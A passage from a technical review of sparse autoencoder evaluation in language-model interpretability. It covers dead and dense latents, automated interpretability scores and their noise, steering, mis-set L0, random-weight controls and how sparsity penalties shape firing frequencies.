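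Even the 0.67 is less than it seems. Bouzid and colleagues tested each latent on equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples where they could. A judge who answered "yes" every time would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

A description vague enough to fit nearly any radiology report would lead to the same result.

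The Boltz-1 study, by contrast, suggests a strong relation, but the researchers only remark in passing that almost no high-frequency latent was crisply interpretable, and they give no scores. The remark comes from an early experiment that compared stable and unstable latents of similar frequency and found no difference between them. For their main test, the researchers switched to latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, but even there only 17 of 141 met their standard for interpretability.

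### Why the three studies differ

"High frequency" covers different ranges in these dictionaries. In the DeepMind SAEs, the mean frequency would be only 0.15% at an L0 of 200. In the radiology SAE it is 1.6%. The Boltz-1 SAE has 2,048 latents, of which 256 are active at a time, so its mean is 12.5% and the average latent counts as dense. Its *k* is also two-thirds of the number of dimensions in the activation (256 of 384), the same proportion as in the GPT-2 SAEs with *k* = 512, where Gao and colleagues found that the whole dictionary had become dense. The uninterpretable band may therefore result from the high *k*. The DeepMind trend also covers a different range of frequencies.

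The scores also measure different things. The radiology test took activating examples from the top fifth of a latent's activations, so a latent would score well if its strong activations had a clear meaning, even if its weak ones had none. The repetition latent that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small behaves like that. The DeepMind test sampled the whole range of activations and asked the judge to rank them, so meaningless weak activations lower the score. Dense latents have more weak activations, so it makes sense that the second test lowers their scores more.

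In the protein study, the judge mostly relied on shared amino acids. A simple rule that used only the amino acid composition of the highlighted residues identified the intruder slightly more often than the language model (36.3% of trials against 34.3%), and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with the model as judge also passed with the rule. None of the 20 common amino acids makes up much more than a tenth of a typical protein. A latent that fires strongly on a third of all residues therefore cannot be specific to one amino acid, and would tend to fail this test even if it tracked a real property, such as whether a residue is buried or exposed.

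The radiology model reads X-rays, but the language model that wrote the explanations saw only text. Scores fell below 0.5 for 46% of the latents, often with generic descriptions of comparing scans. If many of those failures came from the missing images, they would add scatter unrelated to frequency and hide a moderate trend. A correlation over 16,299 latents is also a poor guide to the extremes of firing frequency, because a sharp drop in scores among the hundred densest latents would barely affect it.

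Another problem with SAEBench is that the score a judge can get without understanding the latent depends on the latent's firing frequency $f$. If firings are independent, a random excerpt of 21 tokens contains at least one firing with probability $1 - (1-f)^{21}$. The judge sees 10 random excerpts and 4 that are certain to contain a firing. If every firing is strong enough to count, a judge that gives the same answer for every excerpt would score as follows, depending on which of the two answers it gives.

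| Firing frequency | Random excerpts with a firing | Always "no" | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 70% | 30% |
| 1% | 19% | 58% | 42% |
| 10% | 89% | 8% | 92% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |

A description such as "fires in most passages" would score close to 100% for a dense latent, while a latent with a firing frequency of 1% would need an informative explanation to score far above 58%. Clustered firings would reduce this effect but not remove it. This score could therefore rise at high frequencies even if dense latents were the least interpretable in the dictionary. The DeepMind score avoids this problem because a constant guess has no correlation with anything. With any accuracy score, one should subtract the accuracy of the best constant guess before looking for a trend.

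Low interpretability scores for frequently firing latents also have more than one possible explanation. A judge given 21 tokens of context cannot tell how far into a document an excerpt lies, so it would probably fail on the position latents that Sun and colleagues identified with a simple correlation. The DeepMind result is therefore good evidence that frequent latents are harder to describe from short examples, but weaker evidence that they mean nothing.

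### Sparse effects and simple explanations

The main evidence on effect sparsity comes from a comparison between dictionaries. In the GPT-2 small SAEs of Gao and colleagues, a higher *k* made effects sparser but made explanations based on token patterns worse, which is the conflict mentioned earlier.

Those explanations came from an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that uses no language model as a judge. For each of up to 16 places where a latent fires, it finds the shortest run of preceding tokens that still activates the latent at half strength or more. It then replaces tokens one at a time with padding to see which matter, and turns the others into wildcards. The resulting short patterns predict where the latent should fire, and Gao and colleagues measured the precision and recall of these predictions. One latent they show, which fires on words like "pranks" and "puns", has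 a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another, which fires on number sequences such as dates and times, has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

Mean firing frequency, which equals $k/n$ for a dictionary of width *n*, helps explain the conflict. Token patterns predicted latents better in wider dictionaries and worse at higher *k*, so prediction improved when the average latent fired less often. This makes sense because 16 examples cover less of what a frequent latent responds to. Effects became sparser both in wider dictionaries and at higher *k*, even though the average latent fires less often in the first case and more often in the second. Effect sparsity must therefore measure something besides frequency, and an SAE with sparser effects need not be easier to explain.

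At the dense extreme, as in the dictionary with 2,048 latents and *k* = 512, the explanation scores stop being useful. For a latent with firing frequency $f$, a rule that always predicts a firing has a precision of $f$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2f/(1+f)$. That is 0.002 at a frequency of 0.1%, 0.4 at 25% and 0.67 at 50%. At *k* = 512, effect sparsity was the more sensible warning sign, since it got worse as the latents became less interpretable to the researchers who looked at them.

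Gao and colleagues also tried a score without this fault. They used each explanation to simulate the latent's activations, decoded the simulated values into an activation vector, and measured how well GPT-2 predicted text with that vector in place of its own. If $a$ is the true activation and $s$ the simulated one, the best scaling factor for $s$ is $E[sa]/E[s^2]$. An explanation that always predicts a firing can then supply only the latent's average activation, which carries no information about the text. The score also gives more weight to errors on frequent latents, because those latents contribute to more tokens. Wider SAEs with smaller *k* scored best, so the conflict with effect sparsity over *k* remains without the artifact, at least for explanations this simple.

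Gao and colleagues report averages for whole dictionaries, so their results do not settle whether latents with sparser effects are easier to explain within a single SAE. The work of Farnik and colleagues gives a hint that they may not be, since training Jacobian SAEs for sparser links between latents left automated interpretability scores almost unchanged.

Interpretability scores and effect sparsity should also be only loosely related, because they measure different parts of a latent. The automated interpretability score depends only on the encoder, as does firing frequency, while effect sparsity depends on the decoder direction and the layers after it. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same text as before but wrote another latent's direction. The SAE's automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. The shuffle did change the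 scores on three benchmarks that intervene on latents. On RAVEL, which tests whether latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing others, the score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

### Noise in the scores

According to Chanin's audit, when two SAEs are scored once each, the smallest reliable difference between their scores is about 3.93 times the standard deviation between repeated runs. For automated interpretability, the standard deviation was 0.004, so the threshold is 0.016. The factor is larger than the usual 2.77 because Chanin estimated the standard deviation from only five runs.

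If 0.6% of a dictionary's latents are dense and score 0.3 lower than the rest, they lower the ordinary average by 0.0018, about a ninth of the threshold. Dense latents would have to make up more than 5% of the dictionary before one comparison of averages could detect them. This may be why the ordinary averages in the DeepMind work showed no clear pattern when the weighted averages did.

The score also has a narrow usable range. In a smaller version of the test, with 200 latents, an SAE with random encoder weights and a matched L0 scored 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained SAE. A judge that always answered "no" for rare latents would score close to 0.694, which may explain the random SAE's result.

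Part of the noise comes from drawing new latents for each run. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation on the same SAE fell to 0.002, though this made little or no difference on three other SAEs. Even a perfectly repeatable score would not be enough to choose between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture, each from three random seeds, and split the variation in every score into differences between variants, between seeds and between checkpoints. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance, and automated interpretability was not one of them.

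Noise is more serious for individual latents. If two measurements have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, meaning the share of their variance that reflects stable differences between latents, the correlation one observes is the true correlation times $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. Noël found that differences between latents accounted for 17% of the variance in the size of ablation effects. If effect sparsity were as variable, and the interpretability score had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as

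$$0.6 \times \sqrt{0.17 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17.$$

Averaging over many tokens and several runs of the judge is therefore necessary before reading much into a weak correlation.

### Five tests for a metric

The audit covers six measures: two versions of sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents suffice to classify text; two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier relies on; RAVEL; and automated interpretability. It includes neither firing frequency nor effect sparsity, but Chanin lists five properties that any measure of SAE quality should have, and we can check the diagnostics for these too. A good measure should track the ground truth where it is known, improve during training, give nearly the same result when repeated, differ between SAEs by more than it varies between repeated runs, and rank SAEs the same way when a setting that should not matter changes.

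Firing frequencies measured on millions of tokens are repeatable, except for the rarest latents. The number of dead latents does not reliably improve during training. Bricken and colleagues saw more latents die in long runs, so the count can worsen while reconstruction improves. Two of the audited measures, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, also got worse during training in some settings, and Chanin took this as a reason to stop using them. By the same standard, the dead count is a poor measure of overall quality, though it is still useful for measuring wasted capacity.

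Dense counts fail the consistency test in at least one known case, because Gated SAEs compare well with JumpReLU SAEs at a threshold of 10% but badly at 1%. Most of the tests have not yet been run for effect sparsity. Nobody has reported how much it varies between repeated samples of tokens or how it changes during training, though both would be straightforward to measure on the checkpoints that Chanin released. Testing agreement with known features requires synthetic data, which the next section covers.

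### Usefulness for steering

An interpretability score is partly a proxy for usefulness, since people want latents they can explain partly in order to use them. One use is steering, which adds a latent's decoder direction to the activations so that the model writes more about the latent's concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on three language models, using five architectures and six values of L0 from 50 to 820. A language model rated each steered output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

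The relation was positive but weak. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.298. This is the share of pairs of SAEs that the two scores rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways, so the scores ranked roughly 65% of pairs the same way, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the weakness may be noise, because each interpretability score was an average over only 100 latents. Chanin's figures for larger samples imply that an average over 100 latents has a standard deviation of about 0.013.

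The relation was weaker at higher L0. At an L0 of 50, where the mean firing frequency is 0.3%, $\tau$ was 0.54. It fell to 0.18 at L0s of 160 and 320. At 520 and 820, where the mean frequency is 3% to 5%, it was slightly negative but not significantly different from zero. Interpretability scores seem to be a better guide to usefulness when a dictionary's latents fire rarely, which is another reason to report the mean frequency with them.

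Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token after a fixed phrase. This is a crude measure of the size of a latent's effect, not its sparsity. Selecting latents this way raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and also improved it on the other two models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers kept whichever subset steered best. Interpretability scores did not predict which SAEs gained most ($\tau$ = −0.069).

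They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the most effective latents, but the result does not quite support that. They measured the gain from selecting latents as a percentage of each SAE's original steering score. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, so the same absolute improvement was a smaller percentage gain for them. This lowers the correlation regardless of what the latents are like. Correlating interpretability with the steering scores after selection would be a fairer test.

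An SAE can also fail at a practical task for reasons other than bad latents. Smith and colleagues found that classifiers built on a few SAE latents were worse at detecting harmful requests than an ordinary linear classifier. In discussing that result, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect decomposition into concepts might not have helped such classifiers generalise, so the failure is weaker evidence against the latents than it seems.

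Firing frequency may predict steering success better than it predicts interpretability. In the radiology SAE, frequency did not correlate with explanation scores. But among 50 of its latents with detection scores above 0.85, steering the more frequent ones produced the intended change in the model's reports more often (rank correlation 0.40), without significantly more unintended changes. Bouzid and colleagues suggest this is because the model has learned common concepts better. The sample is small and contains only latents that were already easy to explain.

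## Faults that good statistics do not reveal

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that start with an abnormal reading, such as a high number of dead latents, and look for its cause. Studies on data whose true features are known, and studies that compare SAEs with nearly equal statistics, help show whether a dictionary with few dead or dense latents can still be wrong.

### An L0 that is too low

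In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on toy data, setting the SAEs' L0 to values that did not match the data's true L0. The smallest data set had five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so L0 can be fractional.

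The SAE recovered all five features with an L0 of 2 but not with an L0 of 1.8, even though the second run started from the correct dictionary. In that run, the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature. When the first feature was negatively correlated with the others, they picked up a negative component, and when the correlation was zero they did not mix. The fault would be hard to detect from firing counts, since the mean firing frequency is 40% in the correct dictionary and 36% in the faulty one.

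A larger data set had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, the SAE still learned many correct latents, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some extent, and those for frequent features were the worst. Even so, the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAEs at a fixed L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

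Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report how often the true features fire, but not how often the latents fire or how many are dead. Because the latents' frequencies sum to L0, the mean frequency across the 50 latents must be 10% at an L0 of 5 and 22% at an L0 of 11. About 40 of the 50 true features fire on more than 10% of inputs, so most latents in the correct dictionary would count as dense, and the faulty dictionary would probably look healthier. Features in real models are likely to be much rarer, so the dense count would rarely mislead this badly, but it could still make a faulty dictionary look healthier than a correct one.

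### Why training prefers the wrong dictionary

A case with two features, A and B, shows what the loss rewards. Suppose that A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. Both features have a magnitude of 1, and the SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso work out the first two rows of the table below, and the third follows from the same assumptions.

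| Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Expected error | Latent 1 fires | Latent 2 fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.40 | 80% | Never |
| 0.83 A + 0.55 B | B | 0.154 | 80% | Never |
| A | A and B equally | 0 | 40% | 40% |

The correct dictionary loses all of B whenever A and B occur together. Mixing some B into the first latent reduces the error by more than half. The third dictionary has no error, because it has one latent for "A alone" and another for "A with B". It is also the only one without a dead latent (if ties go to latent 1, as the proof assumes). In this example, the dictionary with the best dead count and reconstruction error has no latent for B.

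The same pressure exists with many features. Let $z_i$ be the activation of latent $i$, and let $r_j$ be the part of feature $j$ that the reconstruction leaves out. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$ to latent $i$'s decoder direction changes the error along that feature to

$$E\big[(r_j - \varepsilon z_i)^2\big], \qquad \text{with slope } -2\,E[z_i r_j] \text{ at } \varepsilon = 0.$$

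The SAE's bias can make $r_j$ average zero, which makes the slope $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, r_j)$. If L0 is high enough, nothing is left out and the slope is zero. If L0 is too low, mixing in a component with the same sign as the covariance reduces the error. This matches all three results in the five-feature experiment.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a related result for a TopK SAE without biases. If, on some inputs, one latent fires while the SAE leaves out another active feature, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Taken literally, their proof implies positive mixing between any two features that occur together, including unrelated ones. They did not observe this in the experiments, probably because those SAEs had a bias.

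The fault can also persist after its cause is removed. When L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11 during training, the SAE recovered the features. When it started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. This favours schedules that start with a high L0, like that of Zhuo and colleagues.

Results on SynthSAEBench, where an average of 34 features are active at once, also suggest that a low L0 does more harm than a high one. Korznikov and colleagues trained four architectures at L0s of 20 and 100 and measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. The similarity was higher at an L0 of 100 for all four architectures, rising from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK.

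### Decoder similarity

If two latents both contain some of a third feature, their decoder directions are no longer at right angles. With components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the shared feature, and everything else orthogonal, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose the average absolute similarity over all pairs of latents,

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|,$$

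as a test for a wrong L0. In the 50-feature toy model it was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. In both models, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that point. They estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200–250, whereas most open SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100. If they are right, many widely used dictionaries contain mixed latents, whatever their firing histograms look like.

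The measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best L0. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the curve was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. There may not be a single best value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

The average absolute cosine similarity between latents also changes little when all the latents have a small component in common. For random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the average is $\sqrt{2/(\pi \cdot 2304)}$, or 0.0166, so a random dictionary would appear excellent. If every latent had a similarity of 0.1 with one shared direction, the average would rise only to about 0.0185. The measure is therefore useful for comparing SAEs from one series of training runs, but a low value does not show that a dictionary is correct.

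### Matched statistics, different latents

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, compared SAEs that were nearly equal on the usual measures. An ordinary encoder computes $w_i \cdot x = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert \cos(w_i, x)$, so a long activation vector raises the score of every latent that points roughly the same way. But most current language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, and the layers therefore make little use of the vector's length. Naihin and Stambler replaced the encoder's score with

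$$s_i = e^{b}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a} \cos(w_i, x) + b_{enc,i},$$

where $x$ is measured from the decoder bias and training chooses $a$ and $b$. Setting $a = 1$ gives an ordinary score up to a constant factor, and $a = 0$ ignores length. When each latent had its own $a$, the average was 0.08 and none was above 0.5.

They trained both kinds on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with 65,536 latents, a BatchTopK *k* of 80 and the AuxK loss.

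| Measure | Ordinary score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | At least 99% | At least 99% |
| Explained variance | 0.770 | 0.771 |
| Latents judged interpretable | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Probing accuracy with one latent | 0.667 | 0.813 |

The last row is the accuracy of classifying text with the single best latent, averaged over eight data sets. The difference of 14.6 percentage points held across three seeds. It is also well above 0.035, which Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference between two single runs of this test. (One of Naihin and Stambler's own analyses counts 64,450 live latents in the ordinary SAE, which is 98.3%, but a difference of that size hardly matters here.)

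To find the cause, they matched latents between the two dictionaries by their activations and decoder directions. They found no counterpart for 55,789 of the ordinary SAE's latents, and 86% of these latents' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. A latent with this pattern and the dictionary's mean frequency of 0.12% would fire on about 0.42% of the tokens in that quarter and 0.02% of the others. It would look normal in a histogram of firing frequencies because it would be neither dead nor dense. The pattern would show only if frequencies were computed separately for long and short vectors.

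Counting active latents on each token would also help. Both SAEs had a target average of 80 active latents per token, but on tokens where the cosine SAE's unmatched latents fired, the ordinary SAE had 328 and the cosine SAE had 122.

The study is less clear about what is wrong with the ordinary dictionary. Naihin and Stambler conclude that it never learned many useful features. But when they applied the cosine score to the ordinary SAE without changing its weights, its probing accuracy moved towards that of the cosine SAE. This suggests that many useful directions were already present but the wrong latents were firing. Naihin and Stambler also acknowledge that some unmatched latents may represent things that the eight tasks do not test.

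They also report that on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall explained variance of 77%. The probing result, which does not depend on this figure, varies between settings. The gap was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary SAE was better at classifying sentiment, and the advantage disappeared in the deep layers of models with an older kind of normalisation.

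### What the auxiliary loss hides

Naihin and Stambler also trained smaller SAEs without AuxK, on 50 million tokens. The dead counts then differed a great deal.

| Model and layer | Dead, ordinary score | Dead, cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 7, 13 and 19 | 54–69% | 0.0–0.1% |

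Without the auxiliary loss (AuxK), the encoder that did better on the probing test also had fewer dead latents. Adding AuxK kept the ordinary SAE's latents alive, but many still responded mainly to vector length, which had contributed to the dead latents. A low dead count is therefore weaker evidence of a good dictionary when training includes a loss designed to reduce that count.

Even without AuxK, the number of dead latents was a poor indicator of the size of the probing gap. The difference in dead latents was largest on Gemma 2 2B, where the probing gap was small, and smallest at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, where the gap was large. The runs differed in width and training length, so this comparison is rough.

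### Live latents and missing features

The number of dead latents sets a maximum on how many features an SAE can recover, but not a minimum. If a share $q$ of $n$ latents is dead, the live ones can match at most $(1-q)n$ features. On SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features, an SAE with the recommended 4,096 latents and no dead ones could recover anywhere from zero to a quarter of the features.

An SAE's live latents can represent mostly frequent features. In the more realistic synthetic test of Korznikov and colleagues, firing probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature firings, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. An SAE that recovers 8% of the features may therefore capture more than half of the feature firings on a typical input. But it misses nearly all the rare features,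 which may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to learning speed. With ordinary gradients, a dictionary entry changes only on inputs where its latent is active, so the autoencoder learns rare features more slowly. If learning speed is proportional to frequency, it learns the most common feature in SynthSAEBench, at 40%, 800 times as fast as the rarest, at 0.05%.

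The BeFOND method corrects each update for how often the latents are expected to fire. This kind of correction provably gives rare and common features the same learning rate near the solution. BeFOND has no encoder. It finds the active latents for each input in repeated steps, in which latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the input. On synthetic data, it recovered the dictionary better than standard SAEs and detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. It also needed far fewer training samples than versions that used ordinary gradients.

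A latent can learn slowly without being dead. It may fire regularly while its direction is still far from the rare feature it should represent, and the number of dead latents would not show this. That number should therefore correlate with feature recovery when so many latents are dead that the SAE runs out of capacity, but there is little reason to expect a correlation when nearly all are alive. The barely active latents that an auxiliary loss kept alive on SynthSAEBench fit this view.

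The two recovery scores Chanin describes for SynthSAEBench also fail to detect when a latent fires on one feature but has the decoder direction of another. One score compares decoder directions with the true features, and the other compares when latents and features fire. Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents would ruin the reconstruction but change neither score. A thorough test has to check that the same latent both fires on a feature and writes that feature's direction.

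### Controls with random weights

Another way to test a measure is to apply it where there are no learned features to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, in some cases keeping the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As a further control, they gave trained models random input vectors, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

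Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. In many settings, trained and randomised models had similar scores, especially the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, as in earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar between trained and randomised models.

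Firing frequencies would probably not distinguish trained models from randomised ones much better. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents per dimension and a *k* of 32, so for a model with $d$ dimensions the mean frequency is $32/(64d) = 1/(2d)$, whether or not the model is trained. Only the shape of the histogram could differ. Many latents in the randomised models responded to a single token, and such a latent fires as often as its token appears. Since token frequencies vary widely, these latents alone could produce a wide, normal-looking histogram.

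A simple count of tokens did reveal a difference. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed the share $p_v$ of its total activation that fell on each vocabulary token $v$ in its strongest examples, and then the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v .$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract features. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy is not a good sign in itself. Some latents in trained models had both high entropy and a high interpretability score, which is more informative than high entropy alone.

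In their sanity checks, Korznikov and colleagues introduced randomness into the SAE instead of the language model. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160, including the dead rate the paper reports for each kind.

| SAE | Dead latents | Explained variance | Probing accuracy with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
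| Random decoder | 0.5% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 1% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

All three dead rates are low because even a random encoder direction lines up with some activations by chance. Explained variance separated the SAEs much better than the dead rates did. Across two models, three layers and two architectures, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, but in only 21 on single-latent probing and 20 on RAVEL.

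Measures that involve the model's later computation may do better in such tests. Farnik and colleagues' Jacobian sparsity did somewhat better. A natural next test would be to apply Gao and colleagues' effect sparsity measure to a randomised model.

### Abnormal readings tell more than normal ones

These cases suggest an asymmetry, which Bayes' rule makes precise. The odds that a dictionary is faulty change by a factor of

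$$\frac{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{faulty})}{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{sound})}.$$

Suppose that 30% of faulty dictionaries and 5% of sound ones have a high count of dead latents. A high count then multiplies the odds of a fault by 6, and a low count multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. If an auxiliary loss gives nearly every dictionary a low count, the second factor moves close to 1, and a low count is almost no evidence that a dictionary is sound.

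The asymmetry is weakest for dense latents, many of which represent real signals. Sound dictionaries may have them about as often as faulty ones do, in which case a high dense count would also be uninformative. In the toy models, the correct dictionary can even have more dense latents than the faulty one, or a dead latent that the faulty one lacks.

A normal histogram of firing frequencies rules out some failures. In one variant of their encoder, Naihin and Stambler stopped rescaling the encoder directions to length one, and 93% of the latents died. This is easy to see in a histogram, as are the dense solutions that Gao and colleagues found at a *k* of 512. But a normal histogram does not rule out mixed features, latents that track vector length, or random directions.

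Nobody knows how common these hidden faults are in practice. The toy models use orthogonal features that fire far more often than most real ones probably do, and the random SAEs are faulty by design. It would help to train many SAEs on SynthSAEBench at different L0s, with and without an auxiliary loss, and record each one's firing histogram and how well it recovers the true features. Measured percentages could then replace the invented ones above, at least for synthetic data.

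## How the sparsity penalty creates or removes dense latents

Training can set the number of dense latents almost directly, much as an auxiliary loss can set the number of dead ones. The sparsity penalty has a large influence because it determines how much a latent that fires on a third of all tokens adds to the SAE's loss. Researchers first raised the number of dense latents by accident and later lowered it deliberately.

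### A penalty that levels off

The accident happened at Anthropic in early 2024. Its researchers wanted to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking activations, so they charged each activation $z$

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bz)$$

instead. Close to zero, this curve rises at the same rate as an L1 penalty with coefficient $A$. For large activations it is nearly flat, so the SAE gains almost nothing by making them smaller. With $A$ and $B$ both 1, an activation of 0.1 costs 0.1 under either penalty, but an activation of 5 costs 5 under L1 and only 1 under tanh.

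The new SAEs did better on the usual measures, preserving more of the language model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced the problem to a large increase in high-frequency latents, the most frequent of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. Varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range did not help, and neither did small changes to the architecture.

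Anthropic had no firm explanation. One idea was that L1 prevents dense latents by pushing down strong activations. In its simplest form, this idea implies that a strong enough tanh penalty should also remove dense latents, but it did not.

This may be partly because switching from L1 to tanh reduces the penalty on dense latents more than the penalty on rare ones. Suppose that a dense latent fires on 30% of tokens with an activation of 5, and that 300 rare latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens with an activation of 1. The rare latents together fire as often as the dense one. Under L1, the average penalty per token is 1.5 for the dense latent and 0.3 for the rare ones combined. Under tanh, these penalties are 0.30 and 0.23, so the dense latent's penalty falls by a factor of five and the rare latents' penalty falls only slightly. Raising $A$ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so their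 ratio doesn't change. Real dictionaries may resemble this example, since Noël found that frequent latents tend to have larger activations.

In June 2024, Anthropic tested TopK and Gated SAEs, which also reduce shrinkage, and again found more frequent latents.

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, *k* = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, *k* = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
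| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard (L1) | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The Gated SAE had more high-frequency latents than the standard one only at the lower threshold. In a blind test on 100 latents, the researchers saw no difference in interpretability between the two designs. Dense latents were a problem mainly at high L0. With *k* = 100, dozens fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable, but the densest latents at *k* = 20 looked acceptable. Anthropic concluded that the tanh penalty might have been less harmful than it had thought, at least for large dictionaries with a low L0, and recommended aiming for greater sparsity.

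Lowering L0 to get rid of dense latents could introduce a fault that is harder to detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 below the true L0 makes latents mix several features.

By January 2025, Anthropic was using tanh again, this time in JumpReLU SAEs. The new penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction and by 4, then takes the tanh. If the decoder direction has length one, an activation of 1 incurs 99.9% of the maximum penalty, so the total penalty is close to a count of the active latents.

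### Why an L0 penalty ignores the spread

A penalty on the number of active latents puts no special pressure on dense ones. The firing frequencies $f_i$ add up to L0, so the average penalty over a batch is $\lambda n\bar{f}$, where $\bar{f}$ is the mean frequency of the $n$ latents. Smith and colleagues point out that the penalty therefore depends only on this mean, not on how widely the frequencies spread around it, and that much the same holds for TopK, where *k* fixes the sum of the frequencies.

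The derivative of the penalty with respect to any single $f_i$ is $\lambda$, so one more firing adds the same penalty for a latent that fires on 30% of tokens as for one that fires once in a million. In a JumpReLU SAE, $\lambda$ determines each latent's threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the threshold, which is zero where one more firing reduces the reconstruction error by $\lambda$. If the decoder direction has length one and the rest of the reconstruction is perfect, leaving out an activation of size $z$ adds $z^2$ to the error, so firing lowers the loss whenever $z$ is above $\sqrt{\lambda}$. A direction along which most activations exceed $\sqrt{\lambda}$ will therefore get a latent that fires on most tokens.

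A higher $\lambda$ eventually removes such latents. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' experiments, the share of latents firing more than 10% of the time fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs, which also had the worst reconstruction. They expected that changing the loss could target dense latents directly, but warned that this might reduce reconstruction quality to that of Gated SAEs. In a LessWrong discussion, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 would also solve the problem. They had not checked this, and had already found that the replacement made reconstruction worse.

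### Charging more for frequent latents

The change that Smith and colleagues made in 2025 adds a second term to the penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_i \left(f_i + \frac{f_i^2}{s}\right).$$

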